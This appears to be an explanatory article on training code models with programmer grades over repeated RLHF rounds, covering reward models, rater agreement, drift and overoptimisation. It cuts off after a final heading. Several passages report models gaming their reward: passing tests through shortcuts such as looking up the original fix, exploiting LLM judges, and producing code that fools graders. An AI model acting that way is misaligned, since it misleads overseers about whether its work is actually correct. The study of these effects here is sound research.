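# Expert programmers as graders of AI-written code in repeated rounds of reinforcement learning: cost, agreement and drift

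## How programmers' grades are used to train a code model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce output that people rate highly. For code, a company pays programmers, called raters, to compare pairs of programs written by its model and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. The company then uses those predictions to further train the original model, called the policy. Each round consists of sampling programs from the policy, having raters grade them, refitting the reward model and training the policy. Projects run several rounds because the policy writes different programs after each one.

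As of 2026, programmers supply only part of the reward for code, and in some systems none of it. Many coding tasks can be scored more cheaply by checking whether the program passes a set of tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards from running code were still dominant, while rewards learned from preferences were growing fastest. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent, names the outcome of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) as the primary training criterion. People mainly grade what tests don't check, such as whether code is readable or does what the user had in mind.

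### One round, step by step

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps: teaching the model by example to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human choices, and training the model against that reward model. The last two steps repeat in every round.

A round opens with prompts, which are requests such as "write a function that sorts these records by date". The model being trained answers each prompt at least twice, and a rater compares the answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required code raters to have work experience in software engineering. For each preference pair (two answers to one prompt, with a rater's choice of the better), the rater read the conversation so far and both answers, compared them on a six-point scale from "much better"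 for one answer to "much better" for the other, and wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. Raters could search the web but could not use language models. Three to five raters judged each pair independently, and any of them could declare both answers invalid. The dataset has 8,857 code pairs in 14 programming languages, with answers from 17 existing models. It is direct evidence of how experts judge code, but it was collected once, not over repeated rounds in which the model was changing.

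The rater judges only which of two programs is better, so the chosen one may still be wrong. Teams also tend to discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected".

The policy needs a score for each program, though, and raters have given only comparisons. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 bridges the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

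Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for programs A and B. The formula converts the gap between the two scores into the chance that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95.

A team fits the reward model by minimising a penalty summed over all graded pairs. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's choice. Suppose the rater preferred A. If the reward model already scored A two points above B, the penalty is 0.13 and the scores change little. If it scored A two points below B, the penalty is 2.13 and the pair has about seven times as much effect on the scores. Surprising grades therefore have the most influence, and some are surprising because the rater made a mistake.

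The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every program's score changes no prediction. A score of 4 from this month's reward model therefore may not indicate the same quality as a 4 from last month's.

Once the reward model is fixed, training runs without human raters. The code model writes a batch of programs for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Teams usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits how much training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model repeats the raters' errors across many programs, and it also scores kinds of code the raters never saw.

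After each round of training, the policy writes programs unlike the ones the raters graded, so the next round needs new grades. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert calls it an important assumption that preference data should come from the current family of models, because different models have different patterns in their output. Lambert concedes that this need "is not well documented", although it fits the practice of large projects such as Llama 2, for which Meta collected data in 14 stages. Grades typically arrive in weekly batches over a contract of about six weeks. Teams spend the early weeks on calibration and often discard much of the data from them. Because teams must book coding work weeks ahead, they cannot simply pause the raters when training runs late, and they pay for grades on output that their policy may no longer produce.

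### What a rater has to check

Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, illustrate the rater's task with a very short program. The prompt asks for the highest common factor (HCF) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The answer is in Python, where `x % y` means the remainder when x is divided by y. With the names changed, it runs:

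```python
def common_factor(x, y):
    while y != 0:
        old = x
        y = x % y
        x = y
    return x
```

The program uses Euclid's method, which is sound. The method replaces the two numbers with the second number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. But the program overwrites y before saving it, so x and y both end up holding the remainder. Given 12 and 8, the first pass sets both to 4, the second sets both to 0, and the function returns 0 instead of 4. Saving y at the start of each pass (`old = y`) and assigning it to x at the end (`x = old`) fixes the error.

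Checking whether the program returns 4 for the HCF of 12 and 8 is enough to reveal the fault, whereas a rater skimming six familiar-looking lines could easily approve it. But a test suite that only used 0 as the second number would pass the faulty program, because it always returns the correct answer in that case.

Edge cases are less clear-cut. In Python, the repaired version returns −4 for the inputs 12 and −8. The answer is 4 by the usual convention, but the prompt doesn't mention negative numbers. A test can enforce either behaviour, but someone must first decide which is right by judging what the user wanted.

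Correct programs can differ in efficiency. Euclid's method and a program that tries every number downwards from the smaller input both find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. On inputs near a billion, Euclid's method needs at most about fifty steps, while the other program may need a billion. A test with a time limit separates them if it includes large inputs.

Ordinary tests can miss security flaws. For example, a version could accept its numbers as text from a web form and convert them with Python's `eval`, which executes whatever text it receives. It would pass every arithmetic test, and any visitor to the site could run code on the server. Scanning tools catch this well-known pattern, but finding subtler flaws takes a person who thinks about how an attacker would use the program.

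Graders also consider readability. An experienced Python programmer might replace the three lines inside the repaired loop with `x, y = y, x % y`, which does the same thing without the spare variable `old`. Some colleagues would find that clearer and others would not, and no test can settle the disagreement. Wang and colleagues told their code raters to check readability by looking for enough comments and an established coding style.

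### How tests and people divide the work

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes the trade-off between ways of grading code. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but "cover only a thin layer of intent". An LLM judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, captures more of what the user wanted, but the model being trained can learn to exploit it. Expert review is faithful and robust but "cannot scale".

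Training on test outcomes also needs monitoring, because a model can pass tests through illegitimate shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. The Qwen Team trained a model on test outcomes alone and ran it on three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repair tasks from public software projects. On average, 28.57% of attempts passed the tests and also triggered a monitor for such shortcuts. Training with the monitor in place cut that share to 0.56%.

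Tests are a popular source of reward partly because they avoid expensive human grading, according to *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). *CodeScaler* (2026) describes earlier reward models for code as unstable, open to gaming and weaker than test-based training, though it reports that its own reward model does better than tests. Masud and colleagues advise using preference rewards for secondary qualities and, where possible, counting them only once a program has passed its tests. Otherwise, a well-presented program that fails can outscore a plainer one that works.

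Collecting new preference pairs is only one of several ways current systems use human judgement. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a general-purpose model, splits training into tasks that can be checked automatically and tasks that can't, and uses a reward model trained on preference pairs for the second group. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also has a stage called RLHF, but it uses an off-the-shelf reward model and collects no new human grades, so the label alone no longer means that raters were hired.

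People also use human judgements to tune and check automatic graders. *Trace2Eval* (2026) used expert judgements to set the weights in its scoring of coding agents at 50% for accuracy, 35% for code quality and 15% for user experience. The Qwen Team compared an LLM judge with human grades on 671 web tasks. The two ranked eight models in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91) but agreed on only 34 to 41% of 15,698 pairwise comparisons. A team can therefore use such a judge to find which model is better overall, but it is an unreliable substitute for a rater's choice on a single pair.

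Experts also write grading criteria. For *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark rather than a training set, engineers at staff level or above wrote 60 tasks, each with a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring an answer). In 55 of the tasks, an attempt can fail on judgement alone even if its code works.

Qwen's work is again the closest case to training directly on programmers' grades. The team collected 125,528 working sessions between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and had an LLM judge label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. Training on those labels produced a model that solved 59.8% of tasks on one SWE-bench variant, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same sessions. The engineers were experts reacting to real code, but they were doing their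 own work and had not been asked to grade the assistant, and the experiment did not follow them through successive rounds.

### Measuring agreement

When tests cannot settle how good a piece of code is, there is usually no independent way to check whether a rater's grade is right. The common fallback is to measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same item the same grade. The same calculation measures intra-rater consistency when one rater grades the same items twice.

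Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters match. Its weakness is that raters who guess will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters each choose between program A and program B on 100 pairs, and each picks A half the time, they would be expected by chance to both pick A on 25 pairs and both pick B on another 25, so chance agreement is 0.5. If they agree on 73 pairs, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.46, which is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

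If two raters accept or reject single programs, and each accepts 90% of them without really reading, both accept 81 programs in 100 (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1 (0.1 × 0.1). Their 82% agreement is higher than 73%, but chance agreement is also 82%, so kappa is 0.

Correcting for chance agreement also matters in real data. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorted research papers rather than grading code. They agreed on 86.4% of papers with three categories and 65.9% with 22, but the kappas were close, at 0.68 and 0.62. These figures imply chance agreement of about 57% with three categories and 9% with 22.

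Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally. This is too crude for a graded scale, where two graders who choose "slightly better" and "better" for the same program nearly agree, but two who call opposite programs "much better" contradict each other. Weighted kappa gives more weight to larger disagreements. The common quadratic version weights them by the square of the distance, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. *Gender Bias and Property Taxes* (2024), a study of recorded hearings, explains that alpha allows three or more raters and missing grades, while Cohen's kappa requires two raters who both grade everything.

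A published agreement figure also depends on how the grades were filtered before it was calculated. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.897 for their code pairs, but they had first kept only the three grades per pair that agreed best and dropped pairs where even those three lay far apart. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset of general answers, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included removing raters who often disagreed with the others. The 0.897 is therefore weak evidence of how often two programmers agree when they first grade a pair.

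Raters can also agree and be wrong, as when two of them miss the overwritten variable in the HCF program. A team needs an answer key to catch such errors. With one, it can compute the false positive rate, which is the share of incorrect programs that raters accept as correct.

### Three things that "drift" can mean

People who run grading projects worry about drift, and they use the word for at least three different problems.

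Raters' standards can change over time, which is called rater drift. A programmer who has read four hundred answers may stop minding missing comments, or start rejecting a pattern in the model's code that seemed harmless in the first week. The standard of a whole pool can also drift as staff come and go. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, from a course on the textbook, that preferences "drift during and after labeling", which breaks one of the assumptions behind fitting a single fixed score to them.

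The policy's output can change during training even if the raters don't. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, gives an example. Partway through training, the model began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and the team added rewards in response to behaviour of this kind. A reward model fitted to grades of earlier programs would have had few, if any, examples of such comments in its training data. This problem is called distribution shift, and it makes grades that were right for the old programs a poor guide to the new ones.

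The work can also become harder to judge. Tasks in Cursor's internal benchmark, drawn from its engineers' own sessions, involve a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public SWE-bench sets. The typical task more than doubled in size between the benchmark's first version and its third. A rater who applies the same standard with the same care will miss more in 181 lines than in ten. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this is a general trend, and that generating complex solutions is now easier than reliably checking them.

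A falling kappa does not show which of these is happening, and may reflect none of them. Suppose two raters each judge 90% of programs correctly, with independent mistakes. If half the programs are correct, the raters agree 82% of the time and kappa is 0.64. If the policy improves until 90% of its programs are correct, equally accurate raters still agree 82% of the time. But both now accept most programs, so chance agreement rises to 0.70 and kappa drops to 0.39.

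Telling the causes apart takes extra grading. Researchers can put old programs back into the queue without marking them as repeats, and a rater whose standard has changed will grade them differently from before. If the repeat grades hold steady but the reward model gets worse at predicting the raters' choices on new programs, distribution shift is the more likely cause. If new programs are harder to judge, the raters' false positive rate, measured against an answer key, will rise on those programs while the same raters do as well as before on the old ones.

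## What theory predicts when grades are noisy or shift over time

Raters who make random errors and raters whose standards shift both put wrong labels into the training data. Collecting more grades reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that most raters make, and old grades can mislead once the standard behind them has changed. The evidence for this is indirect. It comes from algebra, experiments in which a model stands in for the rater, and a few studies of real people judging things other than code.

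### The cost of random mistakes

Suppose an error-free rater would prefer programs written in style A to programs written in style B in a share p of pairs. A real rater has the same preferences but flips each choice with probability e, whatever the pair. The share of pairs in which this rater picks A is then

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

which rearranges to

observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

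Rater error multiplies the edge over a coin toss by 1 − 2e. If p is 0.60, the true edge is 10 percentage points, but a rater with e = 0.25 picks A only 55% of the time, an edge of 5 points.

Smaller edges take more comparisons to detect. After n comparisons, the sampling error of a share near one half is about 0.5/√n, so it takes 100 comparisons for an edge of 10 points to be two standard errors above chance, and 400 for an edge of 5 points. If each grade has a probability e of being flipped, the number of comparisons needed for the same precision grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with error-free grading, that is 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1, 4 times at 0.25 and 25 times at 0.4. At e = 0.5, the grades carry no information.

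Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for training a language model. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Their guarantee covers a simplified class of policies and assumes that the starting model already produces a good range of answers. It also requires a corrected penalty for each pair:

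corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty as graded − e × penalty if reversed] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.25, this multiplies the penalty for the recorded choice by 1.5 and subtracts half the penalty for the opposite choice. Averaged over correct and flipped grades, the result equals the penalty clean data would have given. The team has to know e or tune it by trial and error.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the rater and flipping 40% of its choices at random. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.99 with clean grades and 0.78 with flipped ones, and the correction raised the latter score to 0.94. The drop without the correction was smaller than a 25-fold increase in the data requirement might suggest, but the task was simple, the researchers had removed close pairs in advance, and 10,000 pairs remained for training. Programmers comparing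 two plausible repairs to a large codebase would not have these advantages.

### Reading the error rate off agreement

A team without an answer key can't observe e, but it can observe how often two raters agree. If both err with probability e, independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

The two raters in the earlier example, who agreed on 73 pairs in 100, would each have an error rate of about 0.16. The quantity (1 − 2e)² equals 2a − 1, which is also Cohen's kappa for raters who pick each program half the time. Such raters therefore need 1/kappa times as many comparisons as error-free raters, or about 2.2 times as many when kappa is 0.46.

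The conversion depends on assumptions that may not hold for the measured agreement among programmers covered in the next section. A perfect rater paired with one who errs 27% of the time also produces 73% agreement, so readers can't tell from that figure whose grades to trust. Some disagreement reflects differences in taste, such as over readability, but the formula counts it as error.

### One grade per pair or three

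The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to have three of them judge each pair and take the majority vote. If each rater errs independently with probability e, the vote is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3e² − 2e³. At e = 0.25, that is 15.6%.

The lower error rate requires three ratings per pair. With an error rate of 0.156, the team needs about 2.1 times as many pairs as it would with error-free raters, and so about 6.3 times as many ratings. With single grades from the same raters, it would need only 4 times as many ratings. The table gives the number of ratings needed as a multiple of the number needed with an error-free rater.

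| Error rate of one rater | Ratings needed, one per pair | Error rate of a three-way vote | Ratings needed, three per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.028 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.156 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 25.0 | 0.352 | 34.2 |

At every error rate, grading new pairs once each works better than grading the same pairs several times and taking a majority vote, because a repeat grade adds less information than the first grade of a new pair.

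Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached the same conclusion for classifiers trained on a fixed budget of labels. They proved that one label per item is best when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, which doesn't cover e = 0.25. In their experiments, single labels also did better at much lower accuracy. Most of those experiments used simulated workers labelling images, but one used crowd workers' real labels for 35,000 photographs.

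The result depends partly on the method. Khetan and colleagues used an algorithm that estimates each worker's reliability by comparing the worker's labels with the model's predictions. In one simulation, an older method without this step performed better as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.

For code, the bigger problem is that the arithmetic so far leaves out the cost of preparing a new pair. Someone may have to write the task, set up the software it runs in and generate the answers. At e = 0.25, three-way voting becomes cheaper once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as grading it once. A request for a short function probably costs less than that to prepare, but a task that needs its own working repository could easily cost more.

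### Mistakes that raters share

The predictions so far assume that raters err independently, but programmers with similar training often don't. They may all miss the same bug in a tidy-looking program.

If one pair in ten fools every rater, and raters err independently 10% of the time on the rest, each rater's true error rate is 19%. Raters always agree on the deceptive pairs, so overall agreement is 84%, and the formula for independent errors gives an error rate of 9%, less than half the true rate. A three-way majority vote lowers the true error rate to 12.5%, but even a vote of a hundred raters would not bring it below 10%, because they would all be wrong on the deceptive pairs.

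Khetan and colleagues' results on photographs hint at this pattern. A model trained on majority votes from about nine workers per image scored 0.433 on a standard accuracy measure, while one trained on the dataset's final labels scored 0.512. Nine independent workers of reasonable quality should have closed most of that gap. A plausible explanation is that many of them overlooked the same objects.

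Mistakes that graders share do more harm during training than you would expect from their frequency. A reward model with enough data averages out random flips because they have no pattern, but it learns shared mistakes, and more data makes it learn them more accurately. The policy then earns high scores by writing more programs of the kind that fools graders, so deceptive pairs that made up a tenth of the first round can become common by the third. A later section describes an experiment with human graders that looked for this effect directly.

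Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put part of this contrast into mathematics. They considered a reward model whose score equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When the noise and true quality have equal variances, half of every gain in the score is real. This fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise makes training less productive but can't make the policy worse. If true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, something else must be the cause.

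### Why a reward model goes stale

Quality does fall, and Gao and colleagues measured when. Human grades were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, this model chose the answer it scored higher. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those choices, then trained policies against these smaller models. The larger model could score any answer, so they used its scores to track true quality throughout training.

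At first, the simulated rater's score rose along with the smaller model's. Then it peaked and fell while the smaller model's score went on climbing. Researchers call this reward model overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has moved from the starting model's. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation eats into it. Larger reward models had smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

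Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. A reward model learns which features went with good answers in its training data, and it keeps rewarding those features where they no longer go with good answers. In code, for example, the better programs in the first round might be the ones that check their inputs, so the reward model learns to score input checks highly. Two rounds later, every program checks its inputs, and the policy can raise its score only by adding checks for conditions that can never occur.

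Gao and colleagues used a simulated rater whose choices always matched its own standard. They note that their experiments leave out a second source of overoptimisation in real training, the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want.

### What fresh grades recover

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of collecting new grades in each round. If a team splits a total distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new reward model for each, every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

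R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The extra rounds don't change the α term, which Gao and colleagues interpret as including losses from independent noise. Extra rounds therefore address distribution shift but not independent noise.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Raters who make more mistakes as the code gets harder would break that assumption.

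Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the rater and judged answers to 1,000 general instructions in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models being trained had 70 or 160 million, which is very small by current standards.

After a single round, policies that moved far from the starting model ended up with negative true scores. After four rounds, true scores at the same distance from the starting model stayed positive, however the grades were combined. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained at the end.

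The two choices that mattered most were which grades to fit the reward model to and where to start the policy in each round. Fitting the reward model to the pooled grades from all rounds worked better than using only the latest grades or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The sample did only slightly better than the latest grades, which suggests that much of the advantage of pooling comes from having more grades. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was safer than continuing from the last one, because a policy that had already overoptimised rarely recovered.

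Old grades stayed valid in this experiment because the simulated rater's standard never changed. The finding in favour of pooling can't be applied to human raters without checking that their standards didn't change either.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are less optimistic about repeated retraining. They model the policy as determining the data that the next reward model trains on. When the reward model overrates some kind of output, the policy can learn to produce a lot of it, and retraining on that output can reinforce the error. In small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. It happened even though a fixed formula supplied the correct grades, so better raters alone wouldn't prevent it.

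The conflict with Wolf and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because Gauthier and colleagues assume a reward model fitted only to the current policy's output, whereas the best arrangement in the 2025 experiment kept every old grade and reset the policy each time. Gauthier and colleagues propose penalizing output that would strongly influence the next reward model. This penalty prevented the collapse in toy settings and with a language model of about one billion parameters.

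Other theory from 2026 concerns how much a team gains by buying more grades. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that achievable performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the training run allows. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. The formula fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model played the rater, explaining 97 to 99% of the variation. Returns to grading diminish steeply under this law. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so raises the ceiling by about 41%.

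Together, the law and the earlier arithmetic give a rough estimate of how much random mistakes reduce performance. An error rate of 0.25 makes 10,000 grades worth about 2,500 clean ones. Where data is the limit, performance would drop by only about 8%. This combination was not tested in either source, but it suggests that a team with plenty of grades should worry more about shared mistakes and stale grades than about random mistakes.

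The error bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes a separate term for the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's output. Grading output from a policy closer to the current one shrinks that term, though the theory doesn't specify how many grades to buy.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it better to spend more of the grading budget in early rounds. Its grades also came from a model, and every pair in the experiment cost the same to grade. If programmers take longer to judge later programs, early grading would have the further advantage of costing less per pair. But early grades are also the least needed, because the reward model lacks reliable grades for the hard programs.

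### When people replace the simulated rater

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human and simulated raters over ten rounds of feedback. The task was to teach a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and their majority choice was used as the human rating. The simulated rater applied the task's built-in scoring formula without error.

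After the first round, when the movements were mostly random, human grades produced better policies than grades simulated with the formula. Performance was then nearly identical until the tenth and last round, after which the policies trained on human grades did worse. On a scale where 1 matches training on the formula itself, performance in the later part of training averaged 0.61 with human grades and 0.96 with simulated ones for standing, 0.80 and 0.91 for walking, and 0.53 and 0.60 for running. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people found it harder to guide the policy as its behaviour approached the target.

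Independent mistakes probably weren't the cause, since a majority vote of fifty would remove nearly all of them, and training only on pairs with high agreement didn't help much. The more likely cause is differences that the raters shared, perhaps including a different standard for good walking from the one in the formula. The raters weren't experts and were judging movements rather than code. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the simulations, because a fixed model that grades the tenth round as reliably as the first leaves out the difficulty that people had.

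### When the standard itself moves

Pooling grades across rounds becomes risky if raters' standards have changed. Suppose there are four rounds with equal numbers of similar pairs, and before the fourth the raters stop rewarding long explanatory comments and start marking them down. On pairs where the comments decide the grade, the pooled grades now have an effective error rate of 0.75, because three of the four rounds reflect the old standard. A reward model fitted to all of them will confidently favour long comments. Collecting more grades in the same proportions will reduce the model's statistical uncertainty without correcting the error.

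Discounting old grades is one way to handle a shifting standard. If there are four rounds and each counts half as much as the next, the newest holds 53% of the total weight, slightly more than the other three combined. But discounting also makes the estimate less precise. If the standard hasn't changed, the four discounted rounds give only as much precision as about 2.6 rounds at full weight.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this kind of discount into DPO. They simulated a change of standard by labelling 10,000 pairs with one reward model up to a chosen date and with another after it. Ignoring dates in training reduced accuracy by up to 20% compared with discounting. The loss was greatest when the change came late, leaving few examples of the new standard. In a separate test with an unchanging standard, discounting caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

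These changes were large, though. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the discounted and ordinary methods performed about the same in the main test. A programmer who grows stricter about comments would reverse far fewer than 70% of grades. Son and colleagues' results therefore support discounting more strongly after an overhaul of the grading guidelines than as a remedy for slow rater drift.

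Gradual change is also hard to handle while it is happening. In *PEARL* (2026), three quarters of simulated users reversed their preferences over three passes of training and then held steady. Every method got worse during the change. A method that kept trying uncertain options finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose the apparent best, but only after preferences had settled.

Experience with a commercial chat model suggests that stable guidelines can keep old grades useful. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the developers retrained a reward model as new batches of preferences arrived. Each batch mainly improved predictions for that same batch, a sign that the data kept changing. The batches were still compatible, which the developers credit to keeping the raters' guidelines nearly constant. However, the model was trained for conversation, which has no equivalent of a hidden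 bug.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much individuals' answers change over time. They asked 404 people who were not medical professionals to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with six of the choices repeated throughout. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. If those departures were purely random flips, they would raise the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

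Some of the changes in participants' answers probably weren't random. Many participants relied on fewer patient features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or saw more clearly what mattered. For participants whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, models trained on one session usually became less accurate over time. The same could happen with programmers, but we can't tell from this study how fast, because judging code involves facts as well as values.

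The remedies for noisy grades and for real changes in a rater's standards conflict. Discounting old grades throws away useful data if the rater was only inconsistent, while correcting for random flips blends two standards if the rater changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers can rarely tell which has happened from choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons. Code projects are better placed than most to do this. NVIDIA's raters, for example, wrote a justification for every preference, and such records could show whether a programmer had adopted a new standard or simply missed something.

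## Studies of whether programmers agree about code quality

Published figures for agreement among programmers range from about 0 (chance) to 0.9 (close to perfect). Much of this range comes from what the programmers graded, which statistic the researchers calculated, and whether anyone removed disagreements before the calculation. Programmers themselves probably don't vary that much. None of the studies in this section followed raters while a model was changing, so they provide only indirect evidence about repeated rounds.

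### Student graders with a shared rubric

The lowest agreement figures come from *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which 28 students at King's College London graded first-year Java assignments. Seven were doctoral students, 13 master's students and eight third-year undergraduates. All had at least three years of programming experience, but most had never graded before.

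Each student graded 40 submissions, in two batches of 20 two weeks apart. The students in each group of four graded the same 40. The submissions were predator-prey simulations, for which the first-years had chosen their own species and extra features. The graders rated correctness, elegance, readability and documentation on a 14-step scale from F to A++, using the rubric from the original course.

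Mean Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 for correctness, 0.099 for elegance, 0.055 for documentation and 0.046 for readability. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The best group reached 0.45 on correctness, and the worst scored −0.07, slightly below chance.

One submission completed all the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. Its four graders gave it D, C−, B+ and A+ for correctness. Two treated the extra windows as a serious fault, while the other two gave more weight to the features the students had added. Another submission received two Fs, an A and an A+, partly because of a problem with how the study was run. Anonymising the code had added files that stopped some programs from compiling, and some graders may not have deleted them as instructed.

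Most submissions earned high grades, and only about 10% received less than a B−. Matching grades raise alpha only slightly when nearly all the grades are similar, so Messer and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to this problem, and found averages of 0.59 to 0.64. Together, the two statistics suggest that graders usually gave similar grades but barely agreed on which submissions were better. The low alphas matter more for RLHF because a reward model has to learn which programs are better.

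The study's conditions still differ from those of RLHF, because beginners wrote the code and the graders were not experts. Letter grades also reflect differences in strictness that pairwise comparisons would not. A grader who marks every program two steps lower than a colleague does will disagree with that colleague on every grade, yet both could choose the same program from every pair.

### Grading the same program twice

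Two graders may disagree because each has a firm but different standard, or because neither has a firm standard. Asking them to regrade old work helps distinguish these cases. Messer and colleagues hid one submission in the second batch that the grader had already seen in the first. They had warned graders that some submissions might look alike because the first-years had worked in small groups.

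Six of the 28 graders noticed the repeat. Of the 22 who didn't, only one gave it the same grades as before on all four criteria. The average change was 1.79 steps for correctness, 1.57 for documentation, 1.36 for readability and 1.25 for elegance. In interviews afterwards, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

Matching four grades on a 14-step scale is a demanding test. A move of one step, such as from A− to A, would rarely change which of two programs a grader preferred, though a move of two steps could if the programs were close in quality. Each grader regraded only one submission, so the study can't show how consistent any individual was.

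Graders agreed with one another most on correctness, but their own repeated grades were least consistent on that criterion. Stable personal tastes in elegance and readability would produce this pattern, and Messer and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers may have such preferences. The evidence for this explanation is weak because there was only one repeat per person.

In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) looked for raters who contradicted themselves, but had no repeat grades of the same code to compare. They used two existing sets of readability ratings, both on a scale from 1 to 5. In one, 120 people had rated 100 short fragments of Java, and in the other, nine people had rated 200 complete Java methods. Most of the raters were computer science students.

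The researchers drew 384 pairs of snippets from each set, and the same person had rated both snippets in a pair. Two researchers independently looked for any difference in the code that could explain the two ratings, including reasons they found unconvincing. A third settled disagreements. They found no rational explanation for 32% of the pairs in the 120-person set and 23% in the nine-person set. In one contradictory pair, a rater had called one snippet neutral and a very similar one readable.

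These percentages are not error rates, because a rater may have had a reason that the researchers missed, and careless ratings can look reasonable by luck. The two judges also initially disagreed on 6% of pairs in one set and 15% in the other. But the results support Messer and colleagues' finding that one person's grades are far from consistent. Neither study tested senior programmers or AI-written code.

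### Readability among colleagues

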